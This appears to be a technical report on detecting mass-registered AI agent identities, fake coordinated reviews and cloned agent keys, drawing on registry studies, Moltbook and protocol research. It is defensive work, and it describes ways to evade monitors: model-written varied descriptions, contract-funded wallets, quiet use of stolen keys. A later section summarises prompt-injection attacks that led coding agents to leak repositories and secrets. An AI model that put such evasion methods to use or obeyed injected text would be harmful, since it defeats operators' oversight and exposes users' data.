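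An empty registration is weak evidence of mass enrolment. People reserve names before they have a product, and some presumably hoped that an early agent number would be worth money. Of Liu's first 10,000 agents, 1,816 had changed owners within about two weeks. An operator who wants agents to pass for independent participants would do better to give them complete files, so the empty half of the registrations may be less worrying than the rest.

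*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, of which 238,206 (61.6%) were on BNB Smart Chain. That total is about 148,000 more than the May figure, an increase of some 1,800 a day over 82 days. At that volume, the supplier registering five identities a day is almost impossible to detect. Even if the 1,800 arrived without bursts, the cumulative-sum test would need more than nine months on average to detect five more a day.

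Jin and colleagues found 10% fewer agents on Ethereum and 20% fewer on Base than Xiong and colleagues had found in May, although ordinary use of a registry like this should only add to the total. The likely reason is that Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains' own records of each registration, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public interface to the registry. A monitor that sets its baseline for a normal day from one source and then switches to the other would show a large drop or surge that never happened.

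Registration counts are also a poor measure of activity. In August, BNB Smart Chain had most of the identities but only 2.2% of the feedback, while Base had 10.5% of the identities and 79.5% of the feedback.

### Platforms that enrol for their customers

Some of the heaviest bulk registration is legitimate. Xiong and colleagues tracked the tokens sent to the 50 addresses on each chain that had received the most new agents. These addresses had received 48,260 agents in total.

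An address on Base linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agents and passed on 6,909 of them to distinct addresses. A service that registered agents for its customers and paid their fees would behave this way, but any monitor that counts agents per owner would flag the address as an obvious mass enrolment. Another platform, Execution Market, passed on 125 of its 194 agents to 40 addresses. Olas kept 605 agents in one shared contract, but each corresponds to a different service in Olas's own records.

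Xiong and colleagues could link 9,726 agents, about 20% of those they traced, to seven such platforms. The largest unexplained recipients were one address on Ethereum with 2,500 agents and one on BNB Smart Chain with 3,200, which had arrived one at a time.

The transfers are good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that whoever registers 6,975 agents also runs them, but they don't prove that Nookplot has 6,909 customers. Creating a wallet is free, so one operator could send each agent to a separate new wallet it controls and produce the same transfer records. A monitor would have to check what the receiving wallets did next, such as whether they paid different services at different times or all sent their earnings back to one place.

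On BNB Smart Chain, by contrast, ownership looks even, so a monitor that checked only for wallets with many agents would flag little. But two templates account for 85.2% of the chain's agents with usable descriptions. Nearly all of the 49,187 agents that use the most common template, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", are on that chain.

To find such templates, Xiong and colleagues removed web addresses, wallet addresses and emoji from each description and replaced the agent's name with "the agent". This left 14,530 distinct texts among the 98,702 usable descriptions. They then used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and merged texts that were at least 95% alike. This removed only 547 more texts. On BNB Smart Chain, an average of 41 agents shared each distinct text, compared with about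 two on each of the other chains.

A simple text comparison was enough to find nearly all of the copying, perhaps because nobody had yet had a reason to disguise it. A supplier could have a language model write three hundred different descriptions of a buying agent for very little money, and neither pass would catch them.

The BNB Smart Chain pattern could come from one operator with tens of thousands of wallets, or from a popular trading app that registers an agent for each user and fills in the same sentence every time. Xiong and colleagues mention platforms on that chain that register agents for users in roughly this way, but the ones they list account for under a thousand agents. The registry data can't settle the question, because the registry has never held any information about the people behind the wallets.

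### Who funded the reviewers

Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of the wallets that review agents on Ethereum as coordinated, along with 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Reviews are one of the main things an operator with many identities can fake, and a fake review costs a fraction of a cent on Base.

To get these numbers, Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers by the source of their wallets' first funds. Senders pay a fee for every transaction in the blockchain's own currency, so a new wallet can't send any transactions until somebody gives it some of that currency. For each reviewer, the researchers found the address that had sent the first funds, then the address that had first funded that one, and so on. If two reviewers' trails led to the same address, they put both in one group. They also joined groups across chains, so an address that funded one reviewer on Ethereum and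 another on Base linked the two. They ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that many unrelated people use.

For example, if the dishonest supplier sends a little currency from one wallet to fifty new ones and has each leave a glowing review, the rule will group all fifty. ERC-8004 would not block these reviews, because its only protection is to stop the owner's wallet from reviewing the owner's agent.

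The rule can group unrelated wallets and miss related ones, and the study doesn't report testing how often either happens. People most commonly get their first cryptocurrency by buying it on an exchange and withdrawing it. Exchanges often send withdrawals from ordinary wallets, not smart contracts, so two strangers who use the same exchange could end up in one group. Tracing funds back several steps makes this more likely, since any two wallets may share a distant source. The risk is greatest on Base, which the exchange Coinbase created, because many honest users there probably got their first funds from Coinbase.

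How much this matters depends on *f*, the share of honest reviewers the rule flags by mistake. If the rule catches every coordinated reviewer and flags a share *F* of all reviewers, the true share of coordinated reviewers is (*F* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

| Chain | Reviewers | Flagged | Truly coordinated if *f* = 10% | If *f* = 30% | If *f* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 71% | 62% | 47% |
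| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 55% | 42% | 18% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 90% | 87% | 81% |

The result for Base holds even if the rule is quite inaccurate. The coordinated share would fall to 6% only if *f* were about 90%, with nearly every honest reviewer tracing back to a shared source. That could happen if most of them used one exchange. On BNB Smart Chain there were only 76 reviewers, so the percentage is unreliable however good the rule is.

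The activity of flagged wallets is often more convincing evidence than their source of funds. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the feedback on the chain. They wrote 6,295 of those reviews in one 24-hour period, and 73% of the 21,863 gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, somebody used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. After that, 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The funding rule ignores contracts, so it would have missed these wallets, but Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing who had triggered the contract.

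Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This result doesn't depend on the funding rule, and it makes it unlikely that most of the reviews came from paying clients. On its own, it doesn't suggest that the reviewers had a common operator, because an automated service that tests whether agents respond would leave reviews without paying for anything.

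Payment records on Base raise a doubt about the paper's main conclusion. The rule flagged 713 of the 770 reviews there that cited a proof of payment, or 92.6%, and the same share of those that cited no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the payment field proves nothing because reviewers can write anything in it. But their appendix shows that 669 reviews on Base cited payments that can be found on the blockchain, nearly all of them through one escrow service, which holds a client's money until the work is finished. The rule must have flagged at least 612 of these. Perhaps some operators paid their own agents to look genuine, or copied the reference numbers of other people's payments. Or perhaps the rule flagged real clients whose wallets one platform had funded. It might also be flagging nearly everybody, since it flagged the same share of reviews with and without a cited payment.

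Removing the flagged feedback would leave 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no feedback at all. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures.) If the rule makes many mistakes, this would also remove many honest reviews. Xiong and colleagues recommend the milder step of limiting the total influence of each funder or group. An honest reviewer placed in the wrong group would then lose some influence but not all of it, and the supplier's fifty wallets together would have about as much influence as one.

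### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

On a blockchain, the monitor has to guess who controls the wallets. In one large case, outsiders briefly saw the registry's own list of owners.

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026 and soon claimed to have 1.5 million of them. Three days after it opened, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, noticed a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what each user may read, but Moltbook had set no restrictions. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the researchers could read and change everything in the database, including every agent's login tokens.

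Wiz found that Moltbook's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. It also found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, because the site had no rate limit. The site did not check whether an "agent" was a program or a person typing. Moltbook fixed the holes within hours.

The ratio of 88 agents to 1 owner is an average and may not describe a typical owner. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on Moltbook, links one account on the social network X to 2,328 agents, and the next-largest account to only four. If nearly all of the 17,000 owners had four agents or fewer, they would have at most 68,000 in total. The rest of the 1.5 million would have to belong to a handful of people or to nobody. It's quite possible that many had no owner, because Moltbook gave each new agent a token that a human could use to claim it later, and Wiz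 doesn't report how many agents had been claimed.

One person can hold several owner accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports 18,651 owner accounts, many of which had no followers on X. Some probably belonged to quiet users, but an operator who wanted to look like several owners could easily have opened accounts like these.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, had access only to public posts. They studied 27,269 agents over the site's first nine days, looking for duplicate text, similar names, activity at the same times and agents that replied to themselves. They found at least one of these signs in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. In the largest operation, 136 agents posted the same message about minting a cryptocurrency 2,411 times. There were also 301 groups of agents with matching name patterns, the largest with 141 numbered variants of one name. To compare the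 timing of two agents' activity, they divided the number of periods when both were active by the number when at least one was. The result was above 50% in 160 pairs and reached 95.3% in the closest pair.

Li's analysis of names suggests more mass enrolment, with groups of agents apparently named in batches making up 31.0% of the 22,020 agents it covered. Much of the gap between 13.7% and 31.0% may come from which agents each study covered and how strictly it defined a matching name, since neither study had data on which agents really shared an owner.

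Li found the clearest single case through timing. Four accounts that posted within a second of one another had written 32% of all comments on Moltbook. After Moltbook took action, their share fell to 0.5%.

Li's main timing method helps to separate agents that run by themselves from agents that people steer, but it is not enough to show that agents share an operator. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li measured how regular each agent's posts were by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A value below 0.5 suggests that the agent was following its schedule, and a value above 1 suggests that a person kept stepping in. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the regular group and 54.8% in the irregular one. Two agents with the same four-hour schedule may have nothing in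 common except their software. To attribute them to one operator, a monitor would need more evidence, such as a whole group that always wakes in the same second or goes quiet on the same day.

Comparing these public clues with the owner list would have shown how many of the 13.7% had a common owner and how many fleets the researchers missed. Wiz rightly deleted all the data it had accessed, which included people's email addresses and private messages, but Moltbook could still make the comparison from its own records.

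## How copied keys are detected when they are used

Stealing a key leaves no trace in the issuance record, so the theft can be detected only when the attacker uses the key, and even then every signature is valid.

Milner, Cremers and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, explain how a protocol can make such a theft visible. Each use of the secret has to change something that both sides remember. Straight after the theft, the original and the copy are in the same state. The first one to make contact moves on, and the other falls behind. When the one that fell behind makes contact, its message contradicts what the other side has already seen. (The paper's latest revision, from January 2026, has the title *Automatically Detecting Compromised Secrets*.)

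The simplest record to keep is a count of calls. Suppose the purchasing agent and a supplier both know that they have had 40 calls, and the agent must sign the number of each new one. The thief calls first and signs number 41. An hour later the real agent also calls and signs number 41. The supplier now has two different calls with the same number, which a single agent that counts correctly would never produce.

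### When an alarm is proof

Security software usually flags unusual behaviour, such as a login from a new country. Some of these alarms are false, so a person has to review them. Milner and colleagues want alarms reliable enough for a service to revoke the key automatically. They call a detection method sound if, in every possible run of the protocol, an alarm about a key occurs only after somebody has compromised that key.

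They prove that sound detection is possible only if the theft leaves the honest participants in a state they could never have reached without it. If the supplier's records after a theft match those from some innocent day, any rule that raises an alarm after the theft would also have raised a false one that day. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee detection, because finding the inconsistency might take an impractical amount of computation.

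Milner and colleagues also prove that an impossible state can arise in only three ways.

| Evidence | Example | Who can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A message that no honest participant would ever send | A signed message that reads "I stole this key" | Anyone |
| Messages that are possible separately but not together | Two different calls, both numbered 41 | Anyone who keeps a record of earlier messages |
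| A message that required an action the owner never took | A signed order that the supermarket did not place | Only the owner, from its own records |

Anyone who holds evidence of the first or second kind can use it to convince others, but the third kind convinces only the owner. Certificate monitoring depends on the third kind, so the supermarket can recognise a certificate it didn't request but can't prove to others that it didn't request it.

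A plain count records how many messages were sent but not what they contained, so an attacker who has both sides' keys and controls the network can hold a false conversation with each side until the two counts agree again. Milner and colleagues therefore recommend that every message depend on the ones before it and include a fresh random value. If each message contains a hash of all the earlier random values, the attacker's messages become a permanent part of the history, and nobody can bring the two sides back into agreement. They also recommend spreading the evidence to as many parties as possible and making sure the owner sees it.

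Their strongest design is for the Common Access Card, the identity card of US defence staff, which opens doors to sensitive buildings. At every door, the card creates a new temporary key pair and uses it to sign a statement, called a commitment, that the door system stores. At the next door, the card must reveal the matching public key, which only that card and any clone made since then will have. Suppose somebody clones the card on Monday and tries the clone on Friday. If the owner has used the original in between, the clone's key is out of date, so the system refuses the clone and raises an alarm. If not, the clone gets in, and the system raises the alarm when the owner next uses the original. Each use of the original therefore disables all older clones. The design requires the card to make three signatures at each door instead of one.

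### Counters on security keys

Security keys, the small USB devices that hold a private key for logging in to websites, have used counters for years. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard for such logins, includes an optional signature counter. The device adds one to the counter at each login and signs the new value, and the website compares it with the last value it received.

A global counter, which counts all of a device's logins together, can miss a clone. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs et al., 2019) gives an example in which the clone and the owner's device visit two websites in opposite order. Suppose the counter stood at 100 when the attacker cloned the device. The clone logs in to the first site with a count of 101, and the owner logs in to the second site, also with 101. Each then logs in to the other site with 102. At both sites the counter rises from 101 to 102, as it would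 without a clone, so neither site detects the copy.

| Order | Who logs in | Site 1 sees | Site 2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clone | 101 | |
| 2 | Owner | | 101 |
| 3 | Clone | | 102 |
| 4 | Owner | 102 | |

Each site receives 101 and then 102, so neither detects the clone. This works only if the clone's visits overlap with the owner's. Dauterman and colleagues describe the clone as making both visits before the owner makes any, but then site 2 would receive 102 followed by 101 and could raise an alarm.

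A separate counter for each site closes this gap. If the device had logged in to site 1 sixty times, the clone's next login there would produce 61, and so would the owner's. Separate counters also stop websites from recognising a person by comparing counter values. They are hard to fit on a cheap device. The straightforward method would need over 400 kilobytes of storage for 100 counters, but Dauterman and colleagues fit them into 6 kilobytes. An agent on a server has plenty of storage to keep one counter per supplier.

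In practice the counters have achieved very little. *Signature counters* (2023), a post on the blog ImperialViolet by Adam Langley, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal for certificate logs, recommends that sites ignore them. Langley had never heard of a counter catching an attack. A site that wants to use one must lock the account and investigate when it finds a mismatch. If it only rejects the login, the owner or the attacker will try again, and each try will raise the counter by one until a login soon succeeds. But every site Langley had seen checking the counter treated a mismatch as a temporary error.

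In *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2*, Yadav and Seamons (2023) examined ten popular services and could test how seven of them responded to a cloned key. Login.gov did not detect the clone. Facebook reloaded the page, and the other five showed a general error message, such as Shopify's, which suggested trying again. No message mentioned a possible attack. They then showed GitHub's error message to 80 people in an online survey and asked what had caused it. Nobody suggested an attack, and their guesses included dust in the USB port, a server fault and the wrong key.

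Agents would probably respond even less usefully than people, because much client software retries failed requests automatically. If the thief had made three calls, the real agent might fail three times, succeed on the fourth attempt and never report a problem. A supplier that counts calls therefore has to suspend the key at the first mismatch and contact the owner by another route.

### Refresh tokens that work once

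OAuth services often give an agent a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token. The agent presents the access token with each call and uses the refresh token to get a new one when it expires. A stolen refresh token is more valuable than a stolen access token because a thief can use it to get new access tokens for months.

With rotation, each refresh token works only once. Suppose the agent holds refresh token 7 and a thief copies it. The thief exchanges it first and receives an access token and refresh token 8. When the real agent presents token 7, the server receives a token it has already retired. It can't distinguish the thief from the agent, so it revokes every token descended from the original login, including token 8, and both parties lose access. The result is the same if the real agent goes first and the thief presents the retired token.

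An agent that refreshes every hour will expose the theft within about an hour of the thief's first exchange. The thief's access token may still work until it expires, unless the services check for revocation.

This method can also produce false alarms. If the agent sends token 7 and the network loses the reply, the agent still has only token 7 and will send it again, just as it would if a thief had used the token first. Some services accept the old token for a few more seconds to avoid this, but a thief can use it during that time too. After an alarm, somebody may have to log in and authorise the agent again, which is awkward if it works overnight.

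### Ten messaging apps and a cloned phone

How well these methods work in real products depends on how the products treat customers who have lost their data. The best evidence comes from messaging apps. Several use the Signal protocol, which changes the encryption key with every message and mixes in new random values whenever the conversation changes direction. Someone who copies all the secrets on a phone should be unable to follow a conversation once the real owner and the other person have each sent a message.

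Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues tested whether this happens in *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging* (2020). They set up two users, Alex and Blake, on emulated Android phones, or on virtual Windows computers for two of the apps. After the users had exchanged ten messages, the researchers cloned Blake's entire device and kept the clone offline while Alex and the real Blake exchanged ten more. They then took the real Blake offline, connected the clone and tried to continue the conversation, using four different orders of sending and receiving. The order did not affect the outcome.

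| App | Messages the clone could read, of the ten it had missed | When the clone took over the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Skype private conversations | 1 | The conversation ended, with an error on both sides |
| Signal | 0 | Messages failed both ways, with an error for the recipient |
| Wire | 2 | Messages failed both ways, with an error for the recipient |
| Olvid | 0 | The clone's messages failed, but Alex's reached the clone |
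| WhatsApp | 0 | It continued without any warning |
| Viber | 0 | It continued without any warning |
| Threema | 0 | It continued without any warning |
| Facebook Secret Conversations | 5 | It continued without any warning |
| Wickr | 5 | It continued without any warning |
| Telegram X | 10 | It continued without any warning |

Six of the ten apps let the clone keep posing as Blake. Two of them, Threema and Telegram X, never claimed to recover from a theft, and Cremers and colleagues included them for comparison. WhatsApp and Facebook Secret Conversations also let it continue, although they use the same Signal software as the Signal app, which blocked the clone. The four apps that reported errors did not mention a clone as a possible cause. These results apply to the app versions available at the time.

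Cremers and colleagues suspected that the apps tolerate lost data, and the developers of one popular app confirmed this for theirs. People who lose their phones reinstall the app on a new one and lose every stored secret. An older phone may also send a message and then fail to save the new state. A strict app would block these honest users, so most apps let the two sides start again with new secrets.

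If an app lets users recover after losing their saved state, a clone can pretend to be Blake after such a loss. Alex's app then starts a new session with the clone. When the real Blake next writes, Alex's app can't read the message, so it starts another session with Blake. The clone can repeat this as often as it likes, and to Alex it looks as if Blake has an unreliable phone. Cremers and colleagues conclude that an app that allows this kind of recovery can't fully lock out a clone.

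It can still detect many of them. Their remedy adds a count and a code to each message. The count must never fall, but it may repeat, because a phone that failed to save will send its last number again. The code is computed with a secret from the latest fresh start. If the clone has started again with Alex, the real Blake's next message has a code from the older secret, and Alex's app raises an alarm. A user who lost a phone causes no alarm, because nobody sends messages from the lost one. The count and code add about 36 bytes to each message. Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin, the program that checked the certificate logs, to prove that the method never raises a false alarm, provided that messages arrive in order and the attacker uses the app in the ordinary way.

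This model leaves out another way that agents on cloud platforms lose state. When a server fails, the platform may restore the agent from a snapshot made hours earlier. The restored agent has an old count and old secrets, so a supplier can't distinguish it from a clone made when the snapshot was taken, and any exception for restored agents would also let clones through.

### Two honest copies, one false alarm

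The supermarket's fifty purchasing agents cause a false alarm without any failure or theft. Suppose two of them, in the northern and southern warehouses, share one private key but keep separate counts of their calls to the same supplier, and both counts are at 40.

| Time | Event | The supplier's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | North calls with number 41 | Correct, and it stores 41 |
| 10:05 | South calls with number 41 | Two parties hold this key |

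The supplier is right that two parties hold the key, but both are authorised. If the supplier revokes keys automatically, all fifty agents lose access because two of them placed orders five minutes apart.

The supermarket could run a central counter that gives North 41 and South 42. If South's call reaches the supplier first, the supplier sees 42 followed by 41 and raises the alarm again. W3C lists this race and faulty devices as innocent causes of counter mismatches, so it calls a mismatch "a signal, but not proof" of cloning. The supplier could accept numbers in any order and reject only repeats, as long as it also refused numbers far above the current count. But all fifty agents would then have to reach the central counter before every call, and the counter would not expose a thief who could reach it too.

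The condition that Milner and colleagues proved explains why a cleverer rule won't help. When fifty parties legitimately share one key, calls from a fifty-first leave the supplier in a state that fifty honest parties could have produced. Their verified designs assume that a participant never runs two sessions at once with the same partner, but a fleet with a shared key does this constantly. Synchronised passkeys, which are login keys shared across a person's devices, have the same problem. According to ImperialViolet, they never use counters, because all the devices would have to agree on one value.

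The remedy is to give each instance its own key. The supplier keeps a separate count for each one, perhaps 41 for North and 12 for South, and a repeated number again means something is wrong. Milner and colleagues propose a similar scheme for Keyless SSL, a Cloudflare service in which a website keeps its private key on its own machine and Cloudflare's servers send requests to that machine when they need the key used. Each Cloudflare server would have its own key and counter, and the website could revoke a single server's key as soon as its count was wrong. The website would need to store only one number per server.

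Separate keys also make lost state easier to handle. A person with a new phone wants to keep old conversations, but a failed purchasing agent can restart with a new key and a count of zero. The supplier then never has to accept a count that went backwards, but the platform must never restore a key from a snapshot. An instance that places several orders with one supplier at once still needs a separate count for each connection.

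This approach requires fifty certificates instead of one, which adds log entries and possible false alerts. The supermarket must also protect the credential that lets a new instance request a key. A thief who copies that credential can enrol extra instances, but each one requires a new certificate. If the issuer logs its certificates, the supermarket can find the extra ones with an ordinary monitor.

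### A log for each agent

A supplier that counts calls can detect a clone only in its own dealings with the agent. A log that covers all of the agent's activity could collect the contradictions in one place.

Milner and colleagues suggest a way to detect the use of a certificate authority's copied signing key. Each certificate would contain its number in the authority's sequence, or a hash of the certificate before it. If an attacker copied the key and issued certificate 5,001, the authority's own next certificate would also be number 5,001. The log operator could detect the conflict without knowing anything about the websites involved. If a fraudulent certificate fitted the sequence, that would suggest the authority's own system had issued it, and investigators could start there.

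An agent could sign its log entries in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent's last entry was number 57. The thief adds entry 58, an order for 2,000 crates of oranges, and the real agent signs its own entry 58, an order for 40. Both contain the hash of entry 57 and have valid signatures, so anyone who sees both can verify that the key has signed two versions of the log. This works only if a single instance writes all the entries in a log, one after another, so each instance would need its own log as well as its own key.

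*The Agent Record* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, comes close to this design. A registry keeps a log for every agent, and each event contains the hash of the previous one. Every five minutes the registry signs a checkpoint, and independent witnesses countersign it. The log also records when an agent adds, replaces or revokes a key. According to the draft, one registry runs the system for more than 600 agents, but nobody has yet built an independent verifier from the specification.

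The draft's log would probably not expose a clone through a fork. In the draft's formats, the agent's signature covers its name and the content of the statement, but not a position in the log or the previous event's hash. The hash chain protects against a registry that rewrites history, but if a thief and the real agent both submitted statements, the registry could add them one after the other and the log would still be consistent. According to the draft, an attacker's signatures are "indistinguishable from the agent's" until somebody revokes the key.

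An agent can record a hash of its memory at the end of a session and compare it with its stored memory when it next starts, which could incidentally reveal a clone. If a clone has recorded a hash of its own, different memory in the meantime, the real agent will find a mismatch. The thief can avoid this by never recording anything, and can evade any log of this kind in the same way unless suppliers refuse orders that have no entry in it.

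### Receipts from the services an agent calls

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) moves record-keeping to the services that receive agents' requests. Most tools for monitoring agents collect data from the agent's own process or its operator's systems, so they miss a clone, which runs on the thief's computer and sends the supermarket no data. But the supplier sees the thief's order when it arrives.

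In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent's token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from swapping that key. When the agent places an order, the supplier writes a short receipt with the type of action, the result, the time and hashes of the input and output. The supplier encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it with its own key, labels it with a hash of the token and publishes it in a transparency log. The owner computes the same hash, looks up all matching receipts and decrypts them.

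The supermarket can then compare the receipts with its own records of what its agents ordered. A receipt for 2,000 crates that no agent ordered means that somebody else has the token. This is the third kind of evidence in the scheme of Milner and colleagues, so the owner must keep accurate records. Unlike counting, it works even if the supermarket isn't a customer of the supplier the thief chose.

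Receipts add little overhead. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create each receipt, not including the time to send it to a log, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes.

Looking up receipts by token can miss a thief's activity, because a thief with a stolen refresh token or private key may be able to obtain new access tokens. The owner has never seen these tokens and can't compute the hashes needed to find their receipts. The owner could instead download the whole log and try to decrypt every entry, since the issuer should put the same owner's key in every token it grants for that agent. Based on the laptop figures, this would take around five minutes of computing per million receipts. A full download would also guard against a log operator that returns only ten of twenty matching receipts, an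 omission that the proofs for those ten would not reveal.

Figuera states that no service has adopted Sello and that services have little reason to, because they would do the work while the owner benefits. A thief who used the key only at services that haven't adopted Sello would leave no receipts for the owner to find. A dishonest supplier could also sign a receipt for an order that nobody placed, which the supermarket might mistake for a sign that the key was stolen.

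### Copies that go unnoticed

These methods cannot detect a copied key if the thief never uses it. They also fail if the thief behaves exactly as the owner would and the owner never acts again. Milner and colleagues point out that, to everyone else, the thief has then become the owner.

Less extreme cases are more likely with agents. Suppose the thief uses the purchasing agent's key to order from a wholesaler that the supermarket has never used. The wholesaler has no earlier count for that key, so it starts one for the thief, and the count rises by one with each order, as expected. The real agent never orders there, so no conflicting count appears. The supermarket would find out only from a receipt, a shared log or an unpaid invoice.

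After a thief uses a copied key at a supplier, the alarm comes only when the agent that owns the key next calls that supplier. This takes at most an hour if the agent calls every hour, but it can take a week if the agent places a weekly order. If the supermarket has retired the agent, the alarm never comes. The supermarket can shorten the wait by having each agent make a small routine call to every supplier once an hour, and it can revoke an instance's key on the day it retires the instance. Short-lived certificates also limit how long a thief can use a copied key.

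Evidence of a copied key can also be split between services that don't share their records. If the purchasing agent kept one global count for all its suppliers, a thief and the real agent could call two suppliers in the overlapping order of the True2F example, and each supplier would see a correct sequence. The suppliers would have to compare records to notice that both had received call number 101. Competing wholesalers are unlikely to share their customers' order histories, and publishing them would let every competitor see what the supermarket buys. This is why Figuera encrypts the receipts, although the labels still show which service signed each one.

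### Whose name is on the orders

Until somebody detects the copied key, every audit log lists the thief's actions under the supermarket's name. A tamper-proof log does not correct this, because it proves only that an order with a valid signature arrived at 11:40 and that nobody has altered the entry since. That proof makes it harder for the supermarket to deny the order. Under the scheme that Arbel and colleagues propose, the supermarket would also have to pay for the order.

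The Agent Record draft reduces the problem by logging key revocations. Anyone can later tell whether an entry came before or after the revocation, but entries made between the theft and the revocation remain in doubt. According to the draft, this period can be limited but never eliminated.

Giving each agent its own key leaves far fewer orders to check after a theft. Suppose a thief copies a key at 9 a.m., the supermarket revokes it at 3 p.m., and each of the fifty agents places eight orders an hour. If all fifty share the key, the thief's orders are mixed with 2,400 genuine ones, and somebody has to check them all. If the thief has only North's key, they are mixed with just 48, and the other 49 agents can keep working in the meantime.

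## Limits on copying keys and on enrolling many agents

Even if every purchasing agent has its own key and its own count, a thief who breaks into the server can still copy a key. A security chip can prevent that. Mass enrolment is harder to prevent, but a registry can charge for each identity or cap the number one party may hold, and a cap makes a log more useful. The dishonest supplier's three hundred entries broke no rule, and a monitor could only guess that they had one owner. If the registry allowed each company twenty agents and put a company number in every entry, anyone could check the log for companies that had exceeded the limit.

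### How a security chip holds a key

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security processor, either a separate chip or a protected part of the main one. It can generate a private key that never leaves the TPM. Software sends data to it and gets back a signature, so a thief who copies every file on the disk doesn't have the key.

The signature itself doesn't show whether the key is in a chip or in an ordinary file. Evidence of where a key is kept is called attestation. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, sets out a procedure for it in an individual draft for the IETF. Drake also runs 1id.com, a company that enrols agents under the draft. In the October revision, enrolment with a TPM works like this:

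1. The chip has a secret seed, from which it derives an endorsement key. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half of that key.
2. The agent sends this certificate to a registrar, a company that enrols agents. The registrar checks that the certificate leads back to a manufacturer on an approved list.
3. The registrar encrypts a random value with the endorsement key. Only the chip can decrypt it, and both sides use it to authenticate the messages that follow. The agent's software carries those messages but cannot change them unnoticed.
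4. The registrar has the chip derive its endorsement key again and checks that the result matches the certificate.
5. The registrar has the chip create a signing key from a fixed template, which specifies that the key can never leave the chip. The chip's reply contains the public half.
6. The registrar hashes the endorsement public key to get a fingerprint of the chip, and a central index checks that no other identity uses it.

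From then on, the agent proves its identity by having the chip sign a fresh random number.

Step 4 closes a loophole in the May revision. A chip often has several certified endorsement keys for different algorithms. The May procedure let an agent present either of two kinds, and the index stored a hash of whichever it received, so a chip with both could apparently have obtained two identities. The October revision accepts only one kind. At the time of that revision, 1id.com still used an older procedure, and Drake had tried the new one on four chips.

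Signing with a chip is also slow. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) reports about 1.3 seconds for a signature from a cold start on an Infineon TPM. If fifty purchasing agents shared that chip and together placed 400 orders an hour, each from a cold start, the chip would be busy for about nine minutes of every hour. The May revision let a busy agent sign with an ordinary software key for up to an hour, but a thief could copy that key. The October revision recommends using the chip once to open a connection that then protects many requests.

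### Keeping the key away from the agent

A chip signs whatever software submits to it, so a secure design also has to control which software can ask for a signature. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) starts from five attacks on coding agents and developers' credentials in 2025 and 2026. In one, a malicious bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub led an agent to read private projects and publish their contents. In another, tampered versions of the developer tool Nx stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, partly by telling the AI tools installed there to search for secrets. A worm called Shai-Hulud stole publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into its victims' packages. The other two attacks used crafted text to make agents leak secrets or to bypass their safeguards.

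Ganesan identifies four weaknesses behind these attacks. Any program on the machine could read the credentials, and the safeguards ran inside the agent they were supposed to restrain. The credentials also allowed far more than each task needed, and services could not distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's.

The proposed remedy is a separate program, the authenticator, which keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware. The agent can request an action but never handles a key. The software running the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so a model tricked into visiting an attacker's site cannot get a signature for the real site.

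Before the agent can use a key, a named person signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use and sets an expiry date. Risky actions, such as publishing a package, also need that person's approval each time. Every signature includes a count kept separately for each service, and the service revokes the key if its count does not increase.

Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked three of the five attacks and contained the other two. Nobody has built the full system yet, so these are judgements rather than test results, and the paper has no measurements of speed, cost or how carefully people read the approval requests.

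Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature from the chip, so the authenticator has to check this in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. Some services will accept only ordinary tokens. For these, the authenticator would fetch a token and hide it from the model, but the token could still be copied.

The design does little about mass enrolment. Every credential leads back to a person, but one person can sign any number of mandates.

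### One identity per device

Drake's registry is designed to limit enrolment. The April and May revisions claimed that creating N identities requires N distinct physical devices, which would make large-scale fraud "economically infeasible". The October revision makes a weaker claim, that each accepted device can support at most one identity in the top two of five tiers.

| Tier | What holds the key | Does each identity need its own device? |
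|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | No |
| Virtual | A simulated TPM or a cloud key service | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

Drake now says that even the top tiers rely on identities being costly and accountable, "not on a fixed ratio of identities to devices". One reason is that a TPM can be given a new seed, and the manufacturer might certify the new key.

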